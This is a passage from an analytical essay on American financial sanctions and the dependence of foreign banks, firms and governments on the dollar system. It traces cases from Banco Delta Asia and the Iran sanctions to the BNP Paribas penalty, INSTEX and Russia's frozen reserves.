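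The best evidence of how frightened other banks were is that they refused to handle the frozen money even after American officials asked for the payment to go through. In March 2007 the Treasury made its rule final, and the US government, which wanted North Korea back at the talks, agreed that Macau could release the $25 million. The North Koreans wanted a bank transfer, but for three months no bank would take the money directly from Banco Delta Asia. The Heritage Foundation's *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, written by a critic of the release, says that Washington could find neither a bank nor a country willing to run the risk. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York accepted the money after assurances from the Treasury and passed it to Russia's central bank, which sent it on through a Russian commercial bank to Pyongyang.

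Banco Delta Asia had very little recourse. It petitioned FinCEN, the bureau that had made the rule, in 2007 and again in 2010. FinCEN rejected the first petition within months and the second after almost nine years. The bank had also sued in an American court in 2013, and FinCEN repealed the rule in August 2020 as part of a settlement.

### What a bank risks by keeping a client

A simple calculation explains why banks behave like this. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a client is worth $5 million to a bank, that the bank's dollar business is worth $2 billion, and that *p* is the chance that keeping the client will cost the bank its access to dollars. The expected loss from keeping the client is *p* × $2 billion. Keeping the client therefore pays only if

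*p* × $2,000 million < $5 million, which means *p* < 0.25 per cent.

If the chance of a cut-off is greater than one in 400, the bank does better without the client. At a chance of 1 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million, four times what the client is worth. The break-even point varies a great deal with the bank:

| Illustrative bank | Value of client | Value of dollar business | Client not worth keeping if chance of cut-off exceeds |
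|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | $5 million | $2 billion | 0.25% |
| The same bank with a bigger client | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% |
| Small regional bank | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Bank with hardly any dollar business | $5 million | $4 million | No such point |

This explains much of what people call overcompliance. The client need not have done anything unlawful, since *p* includes the chance that officials make a mistake, that the client's own customers turn out to be a problem, or that the rules change. Nobody at the bank can tell whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, and having lawyers investigate thoroughly may cost more than a small client brings in. If the bank closes the account, most of the loss falls on the client, whereas the bank would bear the whole loss of being cut off itself.

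The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* makes the same point about banks in neutral countries, which have to weigh dollar clearing against business with sanctioned clients. The United States can therefore deter banks while punishing few of them, as long as the perceived chance of punishment stays above a fraction of a per cent. Vague rules help keep it above that level.

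The calculation treats a loss of $2 billion as only 400 times as bad as a loss of $5 million, but a bank that would collapse without dollars has reason to be more cautious than that. It also assumes that closing an account costs the bank nothing. The court orders in Göttingen and Pisa raised that cost, which is one way a government can push back.

### Closing the U-turn

Iran was a much larger target than Banco Delta Asia. The United States had banned almost all American trade with it in 1995, but an OFAC licence still let some Iranian payments pass through American banks, provided they came from one foreign, non-Iranian bank and went to another. If a refinery in Japan bought Iranian oil, its bank in Tokyo could send dollars to a correspondent bank in New York, which passed them to a bank in London where the Iranian seller's bank had an account. People called these payments U-turns because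 the money entered the United States and left again at once.

OFAC had excluded one Iranian bank, Bank Saderat, from these payments in 2006. On 6 November 2008 it ended the licence for almost all Iranian business, effective four days later, citing Iran's nuclear programme and support for terrorism. OFAC did this without a vote in Congress, because the licence was an exception in its own regulations under the emergency powers act of 1977.

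In August 2012 New York State's financial regulator said the British bank Standard Chartered had processed about $250 billion in Iranian dollar payments over nearly a decade, and accused it of hiding their connection to Iran. The bank replied that almost all of the payments had met the terms of the U-turn licence.

But ending the licence affected only payments that passed through the United States. Iran had anticipated this and said at the end of 2007 that it had stopped selling oil for dollars. It could still collect euros or yen as long as foreign banks were willing to handle them.

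### Congress threatens the correspondent accounts

Two statutes made those banks less willing. President Obama signed the first, the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, on 1 July 2010. Under it, foreign banks could lose their correspondent accounts in the United States if they knowingly handled a "significant" transaction for Iran's Revolutionary Guards or for an Iranian bank that the United States had blacklisted over weapons or terrorism. This secondary sanction applied even if the transaction was in euros and did not pass through New York. Congress set no minimum amount, so the Treasury decided what was significant by looking at the size and number of the transactions, whether the bank's managers knew of them, and whether anyone had tried to conceal them.

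Treasury officials spent the next two years visiting foreign banks to explain the choice. They first cut banks off under the act on 31 July 2012, naming Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and the Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf reduced its Iranian business, and Treasury took it off the list the following year. Kunlun kept doing business with Iran. It was controlled by China's largest state oil company and, like the bank in the last row of the table, had little dollar business to lose. China could therefore route payments to Iran through Kunlun without endangering its large banks.

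The second statute, Section 1245 of the annual defence act, targeted Iran's oil revenue, much of which the country's central bank collected. Obama signed it on 31 December 2011. It threatened the American accounts of foreign banks that did significant business with the central bank. The Senate had approved the text by 100 votes to none, although the administration had objected that it could raise oil prices and annoy allies. This time Congress left the president less discretion. The penalties for oil payments would apply from 28 June 2012 if he found that other countries could supply enough oil, and he did find this.

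The act exempted a country's banks from the penalties for 180 days if the State Department determined that the country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil. To renew the exemption, the country had to show another reduction. The act did not define "significantly". By 28 June the department had granted exceptions to 20 economies: ten EU members and Japan in March, seven more buyers including India, South Korea and Turkey in early June, and China and Singapore on the day the penalties began.

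All of Iran's main customers therefore escaped punishment by buying less. India's government said it recognised only UN sanctions, yet Indian refiners cut their purchases and India got its exception. China also objected to the American law. Its imports had fallen early in 2012, partly because of a dispute with Iran over prices, so its exception is weaker evidence of American pressure. Still, large states now had to satisfy the State Department twice a year about whom they bought oil from, and had no say in the standard it applied.

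### SWIFT disconnects Iranian banks

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT.

SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because European law required it. On 15 March the Council of the EU, where member governments vote on sanctions and each has a veto, prohibited the supply of financial messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT cut them off two days later. According to press reports, there were up to 30 of them, including the central bank. Iranian banks that the EU had not listed stayed on the network. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented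 step".

Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled to force a Belgian cooperative to act against determined European opposition. EU law also gave the banks more legal protection than Banco Delta Asia had. In January 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of one of them, Bank Mellat, because the Council had not justified it properly, though the Council's appeal delayed the annulment from taking effect.

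Even without SWIFT, Iran's banks could use other channels where they still had willing partners. Turkey, for example, paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iran used to buy gold. Turkish gold exports to Iran came to about $6.5 billion in 2012. These methods were slow and expensive, and they worked only with some countries.

Other governments supported much of this pressure. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in four resolutions between 2006 and 2010, and China and Russia voted for all of them. The last, in June 2010, called on states to block financial services that could contribute to Iran's nuclear programme. No UN resolution banned the oil trade or required third countries to stop paying Iran's central bank. The EU went further than the UN and agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil from July. European governments therefore did more than tolerate the measures against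 Iran in 2012, since they had agreed to them and added their own, while toleration better describes the position of India and China.

### Oil, the rial and the nuclear talks

According to the US Energy Information Administration, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, and its estimated revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion. It is hard to say how much of this the threat against banks caused. EU countries had bought around 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, so their embargo explains a large part of the fall. The EU also barred its insurers, which covered most of the world's tankers, from insuring Iranian cargoes, and Japan's government had to offer insurance itself to keep some oil moving.

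Iran also had trouble using the money it did earn. Under another American law, from August 2012, a country with an exception had to keep its payments for Iranian oil in a domestic account, and Iran could spend them mainly on that country's goods. After the rule took effect in February 2013, billions of dollars' worth of rupees, won and yuan piled up in accounts that Iran owned but could not freely use.

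On the open market, a dollar cost about 11,000 rials in the middle of 2011 and around 35,000 in early October 2012. Much of the rial's fall came within a few days. The sanctions reduced the supply of foreign currency and made Iranians eager to buy it. The government's cash handouts and cheap credit, which had been adding to inflation for years, also contributed.

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in July 2012, and in November 2013 Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement with six powers. Supporters of sanctions believe that the sanctions led to the talks and the agreement. Richard Nephew, who worked on the sanctions at the State Department and later joined the American negotiating team, argues in *The Art of Sanctions* (2017) that economic pain helped change Iran's calculations, provided the United States also offered a way out. The timing is consistent with this view, since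 the Oman meeting took place within weeks of the oil penalties and the EU embargo.

Trita Parsi, an advocate of diplomacy with Iran, gives more weight to an American concession in *Losing an Enemy* (2017). The United States had long demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but in Oman in 2013 its negotiators signalled that they could accept a limited programme. Parsi also points out that Iran had responded to pressure by expanding its programme. It had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Others credit the election of Hassan Rouhani, who became president in August 2013 after promising to improve relations with the West, but the secret talks had started a year before he took office.

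These accounts are partly compatible. Iran might have refused to negotiate without the sanctions and also refused to sign without the concession on enrichment, but neither claim can be tested because there is no comparison case. It is much clearer that the sanctions shaped the bargain once talks were under way. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made ending the SWIFT ban a priority, and the final agreement of July 2015 provided for this.

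## European firms and the Iran nuclear deal, 2014–2023

In 2012 European governments wanted to put financial pressure on Iran, so it is hard to tell whether they could have stayed out of the American campaign. They did try to stay out after the United States abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018. They had promised Iran trade in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme, and they wanted European companies to keep trading. Most of the large companies left anyway because they knew what American sanctions had cost a French bank in 2014.

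### BNP Paribas pleads guilty

On 30 June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for clients under sanctions. About $6.4 billion of this was for clients in Sudan, $1.75 billion for Cuban clients and $650 million for business tied to Iran.

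BNP Paribas hid these payments. It routed the Sudanese ones through a group of Arab banks, and a compliance officer warned in August 2005 that nine of those banks had accounts with BNP Paribas only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. After some Cuban payments were held up in the United States in 2006, BNP Paribas deleted the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum.

These were violations of primary sanctions. OFAC (2014) recorded in its settlement with the bank that thousands of payments went to or through American financial institutions. The bank had known the rule since at least 2003, when it told staff in an internal procedure, quoted by OFAC, that American embargoes applied "to any transaction in US Dollar". If BNP Paribas had settled its Sudanese business in euros in Paris, prosecutors would have had much less to charge it with. Under secondary sanctions, however, even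 a euro payment in Paris can be dangerous.

French politicians often blurred this distinction. In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Affaire BNP Paribas*, the deputy Jean-Christophe Fromantin objected that the bank's transactions had not taken place on the American market. That was true of the trade in goods, but the payments had gone through American banks.

The penalties totaled $8.97 billion (€6.6 billion). Almost all of this was forfeiture, roughly equal to the money the bank had moved and far more than it could have earned by moving it. Thirteen employees had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer. New York State's financial regulator also suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year.

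The suspension was narrow. BNP Paribas (2014) said it would begin in January 2015 and mainly affect the financing of oil, gas and commodities in certain offices. Those offices could still clear dollar payments through another bank, and BNP Paribas kept its American licences. It also promised to process and control all of the group's dollar flows through its New York branch, and to set up a department in New York to ensure the whole group obeyed American sanctions. The settlement therefore put more of the French bank's business under American supervision.

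The French government had protested for months. President Hollande wrote to President Obama in April that the proposed penalties were disproportionate (Expatica). The foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, called the reported fine "unjust" and hinted that France might obstruct trade talks between the EU and the United States (Smith, *French foreign minister*, 2014), but the talks went on. Obama replied that American presidents do not meddle in prosecutions (The Global Treasurer, *Obama Dismisses Intervention over BNP Paribas Fine*, 2014).

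European officials responded differently, however. Agence Europe's *BNP Paribas, exceptional infringements, exceptional sanctions, says Barnier* (2014) reported that a spokeswoman for Michel Barnier, the EU's commissioner for financial services, said exceptional fines matched exceptional infringements. Fabius himself accepted that it was normal to punish a violation and objected mainly to the amount.

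The case is therefore mixed evidence of domination. BNP Paribas had deceived its American correspondents, and most countries would punish a foreign bank for doing that on their territory. But France had no say in the size of the fine, even though the French central bank's governor said his regulators had found no breach of French or UN rules. Mediapart reported that after the fine, the finance minister, Michel Sapin, asked why Europeans sold planes to each other in dollars. Using euros would have addressed BNP Paribas's problem, but it would have done little about what followed.

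### The United States leaves the nuclear deal

Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the other parties lifted sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement. The United States kept most of its primary sanctions, so American companies still could not trade with Iran, but it lifted many of its secondary sanctions, which allowed European companies to trade there.

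On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the deal, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Companies had 90 days, until 6 August, to end some kinds of business, such as trade in gold and other metals, and 180 days, until 4 November, to end the rest, including oil and most banking (Crowell & Moring, *Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2018). American officials warned of "severe consequences" for those who carried on (Steptoe, *President Announces Withdrawal from JCPOA and Reimposition of Nuclear-Based Sanctions on Iran*).

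France, Germany and Britain wanted to keep the agreement alive, and Iran wanted them to guarantee that its oil sales and foreign investment would continue. The three countries admitted within days that they would struggle to give such guarantees, Hart Energy reported.

### Total's calculation

The French oil company Total, now called TotalEnergies, signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of South Pars, an enormous gas field in the Gulf, to supply Iranian consumers. Total held 50.1 per cent of the project, with Chinese and Iranian state companies as partners. The contract complied with French and European law, and with American law at the time.

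In May 2018 the company explained in Total's *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* why it could not risk secondary sanctions:

- American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations.
- American shareholders owned more than 30 per cent of the company.
- It had more than $10 billion of capital invested in the United States.

Total had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project and said that leaving would not affect its target of raising production by 5 per cent a year.

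The break-even calculation for a bank and its client also applies to Total. Suppose the project was worth $1 billion to the company, about as much as it had planned to invest at first, and American penalties would have cost it only its $10 billion of American assets. Staying in Iran would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of those penalties was below 10 per cent. Total also stood to lose its American lenders and shareholders, so the real threshold was lower, and any board would have found it easy to decide to leave.

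Very little of the danger came from dollar payments. Total could have paid its Iranian contractors in euros from its own cash, without using New York banks, and still have lost its American lenders, shareholders and assets. The payment channel that European governments later built to avoid the dollar therefore could not have kept Total in Iran. It was better suited to companies with no American business. Jason Gammel, an oil analyst, told Fortune (2018) that "niche players" might still gain more from trading with Iran than they risked, but that they would be few and short of capital.

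Total asked for a waiver from secondary sanctions. The French and European authorities supported the request, so governments that rejected the American measures were asking Washington to exempt a company from them. Total did not get the waiver, and DW's *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran* reported its departure in August. Iranian state media said that its Chinese partner, CNPC, had taken over its share, but by October 2019 CNPC had left too, according to Iran's oil minister.

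### A law against obeying American law

The EU's first response was to revive a regulation from 1996, usually called the blocking statute. The EU had adopted it against American sanctions on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and then hardly used it because Washington agreed to hold back on enforcing those sanctions against Europeans. In August 2018 the European Commission added the reimposed Iran sanctions to the list of laws that the statute covers. It works in four ways:

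- European courts and authorities may not recognise or enforce foreign decisions based on the listed American laws.
- European companies may not comply with those laws. The Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU.
- Anyone who suffers a loss because of the listed laws may sue whoever caused it.
- Each member state must set penalties for companies that break the rules.

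The EU's blocking statute is meant to make a foreign government hesitate to punish companies for obeying the law at home, and to let companies that want to stay in a market point to a legal duty. In 2018 it could work only if the United States backed down, as it had in the 1990s, or if European companies feared European penalties more than American ones.

The EU's blocking statute gave European firms little reason to stay in Iran. The maximum fine in Germany for breaking it was €500,000. BNP Paribas had paid the United States about 13,000 times as much, and although its offence was different, company lawyers were unlikely to overlook the difference in scale. The statute's ban on enforcing American decisions protected property in Europe, but not the $10 billion in assets that Total had in the United States. The right to sue for damages was of little use because the US government had caused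 the loss and could claim immunity in European courts. Companies could also still leave Iran for ordinary commercial reasons, which gave them an incentive to find some. Total left within weeks of the statute's 2018 update, and France seems never to have fined it.

### SWIFT under opposite orders

SWIFT faced the same conflict that autumn. It had reconnected most Iranian banks after the nuclear deal took effect. Now the United States told SWIFT that it was expected to cut them off again and might face sanctions if it refused, while the EU tried to forbid it to comply, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

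On 5 November, the day the remaining sanctions took effect, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step "regrettable" and, without mentioning American sanctions, said it had acted for "the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system", as The Times of Israel's *SWIFT network suspends Iran banks as US sanctions take force* reported. That wording made sense for a Belgian company that wanted to do what Washington asked without admitting to a breach of the blocking statute.

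Farrell and Newman suggest that the United States might struggle to compel SWIFT to act against determined European opposition. The events of 2018 test this only partially. Europe was opposed, but no European authority seems to have punished SWIFT under the EU's blocking statute, so the statute is weak evidence that the opposition was determined.

### What a company must show when it drops a client

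Eleven days after SWIFT's announcement, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany. The bank could not do business in Germany without these services, and it had always paid its bills on time. But it was on OFAC's list, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Telekom also cancelled the contracts of at least four other listed companies with links to Iran.

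A court in Hamburg ordered Telekom to respect the notice periods. In December Telekom gave notice again, this time without stating a reason. Bank Melli argued that Telekom's only reason was to comply with American sanctions, which the blocking statute forbids. The Hamburg appeal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the statute, and the Court answered in December 2021 in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*.

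Telekom's side could point out that no American official had ordered it to do anything. The judges held that this made no difference, because the American laws can take effect through "the mere threat" of legal consequences. They then explained how a case like this should proceed:

1. A company may end a contract with a listed client without giving reasons, if national law allows that.
2. If the client sues, and the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with American sanctions, the company must prove that it was not. The judges shifted the burden of proof because a client can rarely get hold of a company's internal documents.
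3. If the company cannot prove this and had no authorisation from the Commission, a court may annul the termination, so that the contract continues.
4. But the court may not do so if the effects on the company would be disproportionate. It has to weigh the aims of the blocking statute against how likely the company is to suffer losses and how large they would be.

Telekom's timing and its treatment of the other Iranian clients would presumably count as evidence at the second step. At the fourth step, Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for permission to comply, and this counted against it.

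The ruling made the blocking statute harder to evade. A company that does not give its reasons for dropping a client now runs a risk in court. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, the court's adviser, had wanted to go further and require companies to justify themselves from the start. However, the proportionality test makes the law most lenient toward the companies under the most American pressure, because the more a company earns in the United States, the larger its possible losses and the stronger its argument for dropping the client. A regional company with no American customers could not use this argument, but it would also have little reason to drop the client.

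It would be unfair to blame the judges for this, because without the test European companies would have had to bear the full cost of a dispute between governments. The Hamburg court had already worried that an authorisation would be hard to get and that the right to sue for damages would not make up for the risk. Telekom would have needed protection in the American market, which neither court could offer.

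### INSTEX

France, Germany and Britain founded the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, or INSTEX, in January 2019. Seven other European governments later became shareholders. The company was supposed to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border, since most banks refused to handle such payments.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Normally the hospital would send money to Germany and the Italian company would send money to Iran. With INSTEX, the Italian company's euros go to the German company, and the hospital's rials go to the grower through a partner organisation in Iran. Both sellers are paid, and no bank has to make a payment between Europe and Iran.

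The arrangement works only if European sales to Iran and purchases from Iran match in value. If Europeans sell goods worth €10 million to Iran and buy goods worth €1 million, the purchases cover only €1 million of the sales, and somebody has to provide the other €9 million. Iranian oil could have closed the gap, but Europeans stopped buying it in May 2019, when the United States cancelled the last exemptions. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* says that Europe then had a large trade surplus with Iran, and that its governments never worked out how to supply INSTEX with the missing euros.

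They put little else into it. At first, the foreign ministry officials running the project were often quite junior, and many of the finance ministries and central banks they asked for help were reluctant to work on something meant to blunt American sanctions.

INSTEX completed its first transaction in March 2020, more than a year after its founding, a sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood treatment. No other transaction is known. American sanctions largely exempted medicine, so the sale did not test how Washington would react to a trade it had forbidden. The company began seeking a French banking licence in 2021, but the effort stopped early the next year. The shareholders voted to liquidate INSTEX on 9 March 2023.

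The founding governments blamed Iran for INSTEX's closure. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) says that Iran agreed to only one transaction and blocked every other proposal for political reasons, even though European exporters were keen to use the system. It also calls the closure a purely commercial decision, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about political obstruction. By then Iran was supplying drones to Russia and violently suppressing protests at home, so European governments had other reasons not to want a company for trade with Iran.

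Bourse & Bazaar puts most of the blame on Europe, but its account is by someone who helped propose a company like INSTEX in 2018 and so had some reason to defend the idea and fault its execution. Both explanations are probably partly right. Iran could have stopped INSTEX on its own by refusing to cooperate, and it had little reason to cooperate with a scheme that offered medicine when it wanted to sell oil. INSTEX failed before the United States had to act against it, so it is poor evidence that the United States can defeat any alternative payment system.

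### The three conditions, and who chose what

The evidence of dependence is strong for large companies. Total could not have replaced its American lenders without great expense, and the Telekom group could not have replaced the half of its turnover that came from the United States. Smaller companies without American business depended on the United States mainly through their banks. The evidence is weaker for states, because the French state borrows far less from American banks than Total did. But a government that wants trade with Iran needs companies and banks to carry it out, and those able to do much of it had the most to lose in the United States.

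The BNP Paribas case left little doubt about the American capacity to interfere. In 2018 the threat was enough, so the United States did not have to use that capacity against Total, SWIFT or Telekom.

European governments tried almost everything short of retaliation to gain some control over American sanctions. They had signed an agreement with the United States, and the Security Council had endorsed it, yet a president could leave it with an announcement. They asked for exemptions and did not get the one Total needed. They passed a law, but it bound only their own companies. American institutions imposed some limits. The prosecutors of BNP Paribas had to bring their case under existing statutes, and a judge had to accept the plea. Those limits protect foreigners to some extent, but foreigners do not control them. BNP's final penalty was lower than the $10 billion newspapers had reported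 beforehand, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether French lobbying helped reduce it.

A defender of the United States could reply that nobody forced Europe to do anything, since companies chose the larger of two markets and governments could have resisted but decided that Iran was not worth it. Much of this is true. Total had spent very little on the project it gave up. Governments could have lent INSTEX the missing euros, fined companies heavily for complying with American sanctions, offered to compensate those that stayed in Iran, or threatened American companies in Europe with similar penalties.

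The reply is largely convincing about the governments. They had alternatives but disliked the consequences of using them, and they never consented to the American policy, so their conduct fits the definition of toleration. The reply is less convincing about the companies. Total had already compared the Iranian and American markets in 2017, when it could operate in both, and had decided to invest in Iran. In 2018 the United States made it choose between them. Total still had a choice, but made it under threat, which is coercion in the ordinary sense.

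The reply also does not show that Europe was free from domination, since a dominated state may still be able to escape if it accepts heavy losses. We don't know how heavy those losses would have been in 2018, because European governments never offered companies enough protection to test whether they would stay in Iran.

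## Russia's frozen reserves and the banks of third countries, 2022–2026

European governments, which could not keep their companies in Iran against American wishes in 2018, joined the United States in using financial power four years later. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland barred almost all dealings with the Russian central bank. Russia lost the use of about half its reserves, which totalled $643.2 billion that month according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022).

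### Debts on other people's books

Apart from gold, a country's reserves are mostly money that foreigners owe to its central bank. Suppose the Russian central bank owned a Canadian government bond worth 100 million Canadian dollars. It kept the bond through Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. New Lines Institute's *Resolving Accountability Over Russian State Assets* (2025) explains what happens to a bond like this:

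1. The Canadian government owes the money to the Russian central bank. Euroclear keeps the record and passes on the interest.
2. When the bond falls due, the government pays the 100 million into Euroclear's account at a bank in Canada.
3. The Canadian bank now owes the money to Euroclear, and Euroclear owes the same amount to the Russian central bank.

Normally the last stage, in which the owner tells Euroclear to buy another bond or send the money elsewhere, might take only moments. Since 2022, EU law has forbidden Euroclear to act on the Russian bank's instructions, and Canadian sanctions restrict the bank in Canada too. These restrictions stop Russia from collecting the money it is still owed, without anyone having to seize it.

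As the bonds matured, Euroclear's cash holdings grew from about €23 billion in February 2022 to €176 billion from Russian assets alone by September 2024. The change from bonds to cash also affected who has power over the money. Belgium can regulate what Euroclear owes to Russia, and Canada can regulate what the Canadian bank owes to Euroclear. Zelikow (2024), who advised on the New Lines report, calls the United States a "partner custodian" of the funds and counts at least eight other countries in a similar position.

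Reuters reported that Russia could still use its gold, which it kept at home, and its yuan, which it had invested in China. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of the Bank of Russia, told parliament that the bank had been preparing since 2014 for a crisis in which Russia might lose access to most reserve currencies (Bank of Russia, 2022). But a yuan reserve is also a claim on institutions abroad, and it is safe from Western governments only because China controls it.

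### Russia had already sold most of its dollars

*Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, puts Russia's frozen reserves at about €210 billion in the EU, €260 billion in the EU and G7 combined, and perhaps nearly €300 billion worldwide. Euroclear, a company in Brussels, held about €180 billion of the Russian central bank's assets in 2024, between 60 and 70 per cent of the frozen total.

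The New Lines report compares what Russia said it held in Western currencies at the end of 2021 with what outsiders can trace. The amounts are in billions of dollars at the exchange rates of September 2024:

| Currency | Russia's holdings, end of 2021 | Amount New Lines could trace |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 204.4 | 165.1 |
| US dollar | 66.8 | 19.1 to 40.2 |
| Pound sterling | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Japanese yen | 29.1 | 29.1 (assumed) |
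| Canadian dollar | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| Australian dollar | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Singapore dollar | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The euro figure includes money that Russia kept directly in France and Switzerland. Between $72 billion and $93 billion is missing from the second column. Russia may have moved some of it before the invasion, and governments have disclosed very little. The US Treasury has acknowledged about $5 billion in the United States and classified the total. New Lines wants governments to use the money for Ukraine and publish more about it, but most of its numbers come from Euroclear and official statements.

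Dollars were a small part of the total because Russia had been selling them. According to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*, the central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 21.2 to 10.9 per cent during 2021 and raised the euro's from 29.2 to 33.9 per cent. The shift made sense as protection against the United States but left Russia exposed if Europe acted too.

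If the United States had frozen every dollar Russia owned and no other country had acted, Russia would have lost the use of about $67 billion. It might have lost more, since the United States could have threatened Euroclear, which needs dollar accounts, as it had threatened SWIFT over Iran. We can't know whether that would have worked, because the EU acted at once and willingly. The freeze is therefore good evidence of what the countries that issue the main reserve currencies can do together, but much weaker evidence of the dollar's power on its own.

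### Seven banks off SWIFT

On 2 March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. SWIFT cut them off ten days later. The EU left out Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, because European companies used them to pay for Russian oil and gas. It added Sberbank in June but not Gazprombank. OFAC similarly licensed energy payments, and kept renewing the licence until March 2025.

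European governments had good reason to be careful, because Russia had supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports in 2021. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, estimated that Russia earned €93 billion from fossil fuels in the first 100 days of the war and that EU countries paid 61 per cent of it. President Putin tried to use this dependence by decreeing that buyers in "unfriendly" countries had to pay for gas through Gazprombank accounts that would convert their money into roubles. In April, Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused.

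Meanwhile Russian companies replaced much of their use of dollars and euros with roubles and yuan. The combined share of the dollar and euro in payments for exports fell from about 87 per cent at the start of 2022 to 48 per cent at the end, according to Russian central bank data. The rouble's share rose from 12 to 34 per cent, and the yuan's from almost nothing to 16 per cent. The yuan's share of payments for imports rose from 4 to 23 per cent (Fabrichnaya, 2023, *Russians moved more FX holdings to foreign banks in 2022*). Trade between Russia and China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023, and officials in Moscow said that nearly all of it had moved to roubles and yuan.

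American primary sanctions mostly do not apply to a payment in yuan from Moscow to Shanghai. To stop the payment, Washington had to threaten the bank in Shanghai.

### The order of December 2023

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury punish any foreign bank that handled transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base, or significant transactions for companies on the US sanctions list in certain sectors, such as technology and construction. The Treasury could cut off the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or freeze all its property there. Like the Iran statute of 2010, the order covered transactions in any currency, but unlike the statute, it put a bank at risk even if a customer had deceived it.

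In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia programme, including Sberbank and VTB. The number of names rose from roughly 1,200 to more than 4,000. A Chinese bank that accepted a Sberbank customer's payment for washing machines could now put its dollar accounts at risk.

Exports to Russia soon fell. China's, which had grown rapidly in 2023, were about 16 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year before and about 14 per cent lower in April. Türkiye's fell by about a third in the first quarter. Several large Chinese banks stopped taking payments from Russian banks on the US list, and Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a smaller bank that many Russian importers had used, told clients it was ending its Russian business. Banks in the United Arab Emirates closed accounts linked to Russian trade. Russian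 oil companies reported waiting weeks or months for payments from buyers' banks in the Emirates, China and Türkiye.

Some of this had other causes. Russian demand for some goods was slowing, and Türkiye had already restricted the transit of certain Western products. But Russia's central bank blamed payment problems for much of the fall in imports that year, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American policy.

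The effect wore off, at least for China. Its exports to Russia ended 2024 about 4 per cent higher than in 2023. By then Russian importers had found several ways to pay:

- VTB's branch in Shanghai, where companies queued for months to open accounts.
- Small Chinese banks near the border with little or no dollar business, which had about as much to fear from Washington as the Bank of Kunlun had in 2012.
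- Payment agents in places such as Hong Kong, the Emirates and Kyrgyzstan, who passed the money through companies with no visible link to Russia and charged a percentage for it.
- Netting of the kind INSTEX had tried with Iran, though Russia and China had vastly more trade to match.
- Cryptocurrency, which Russia legalised for foreign trade in 2024, and occasionally barter.

The order made trade slower and more expensive without stopping it, and the United States achieved this while punishing hardly any banks. The clearest case of punishment is Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which the Treasury blocked in January 2025. Much of the burden fell on lawful business because banks, which can rarely tell a drone part from a dishwasher part, overcomplied.

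The EU began doing something similar in July 2025, when it put two small banks in north-eastern China on its sanctions list for helping Russia. China responded in August by forbidding Chinese organisations to deal with two Lithuanian banks. It had not retaliated like this over the American order, possibly because its banks had far more to lose in the United States than in Lithuania.

### Rosneft, Lukoil and the owners of European refineries

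On 22 October 2025 the United States put Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, on its sanctions list. American sanctions automatically extend to any company in which a listed owner owns at least half the shares, so they also applied to Lukoil's refineries and filling stations in the EU, which were operating legally under EU law.

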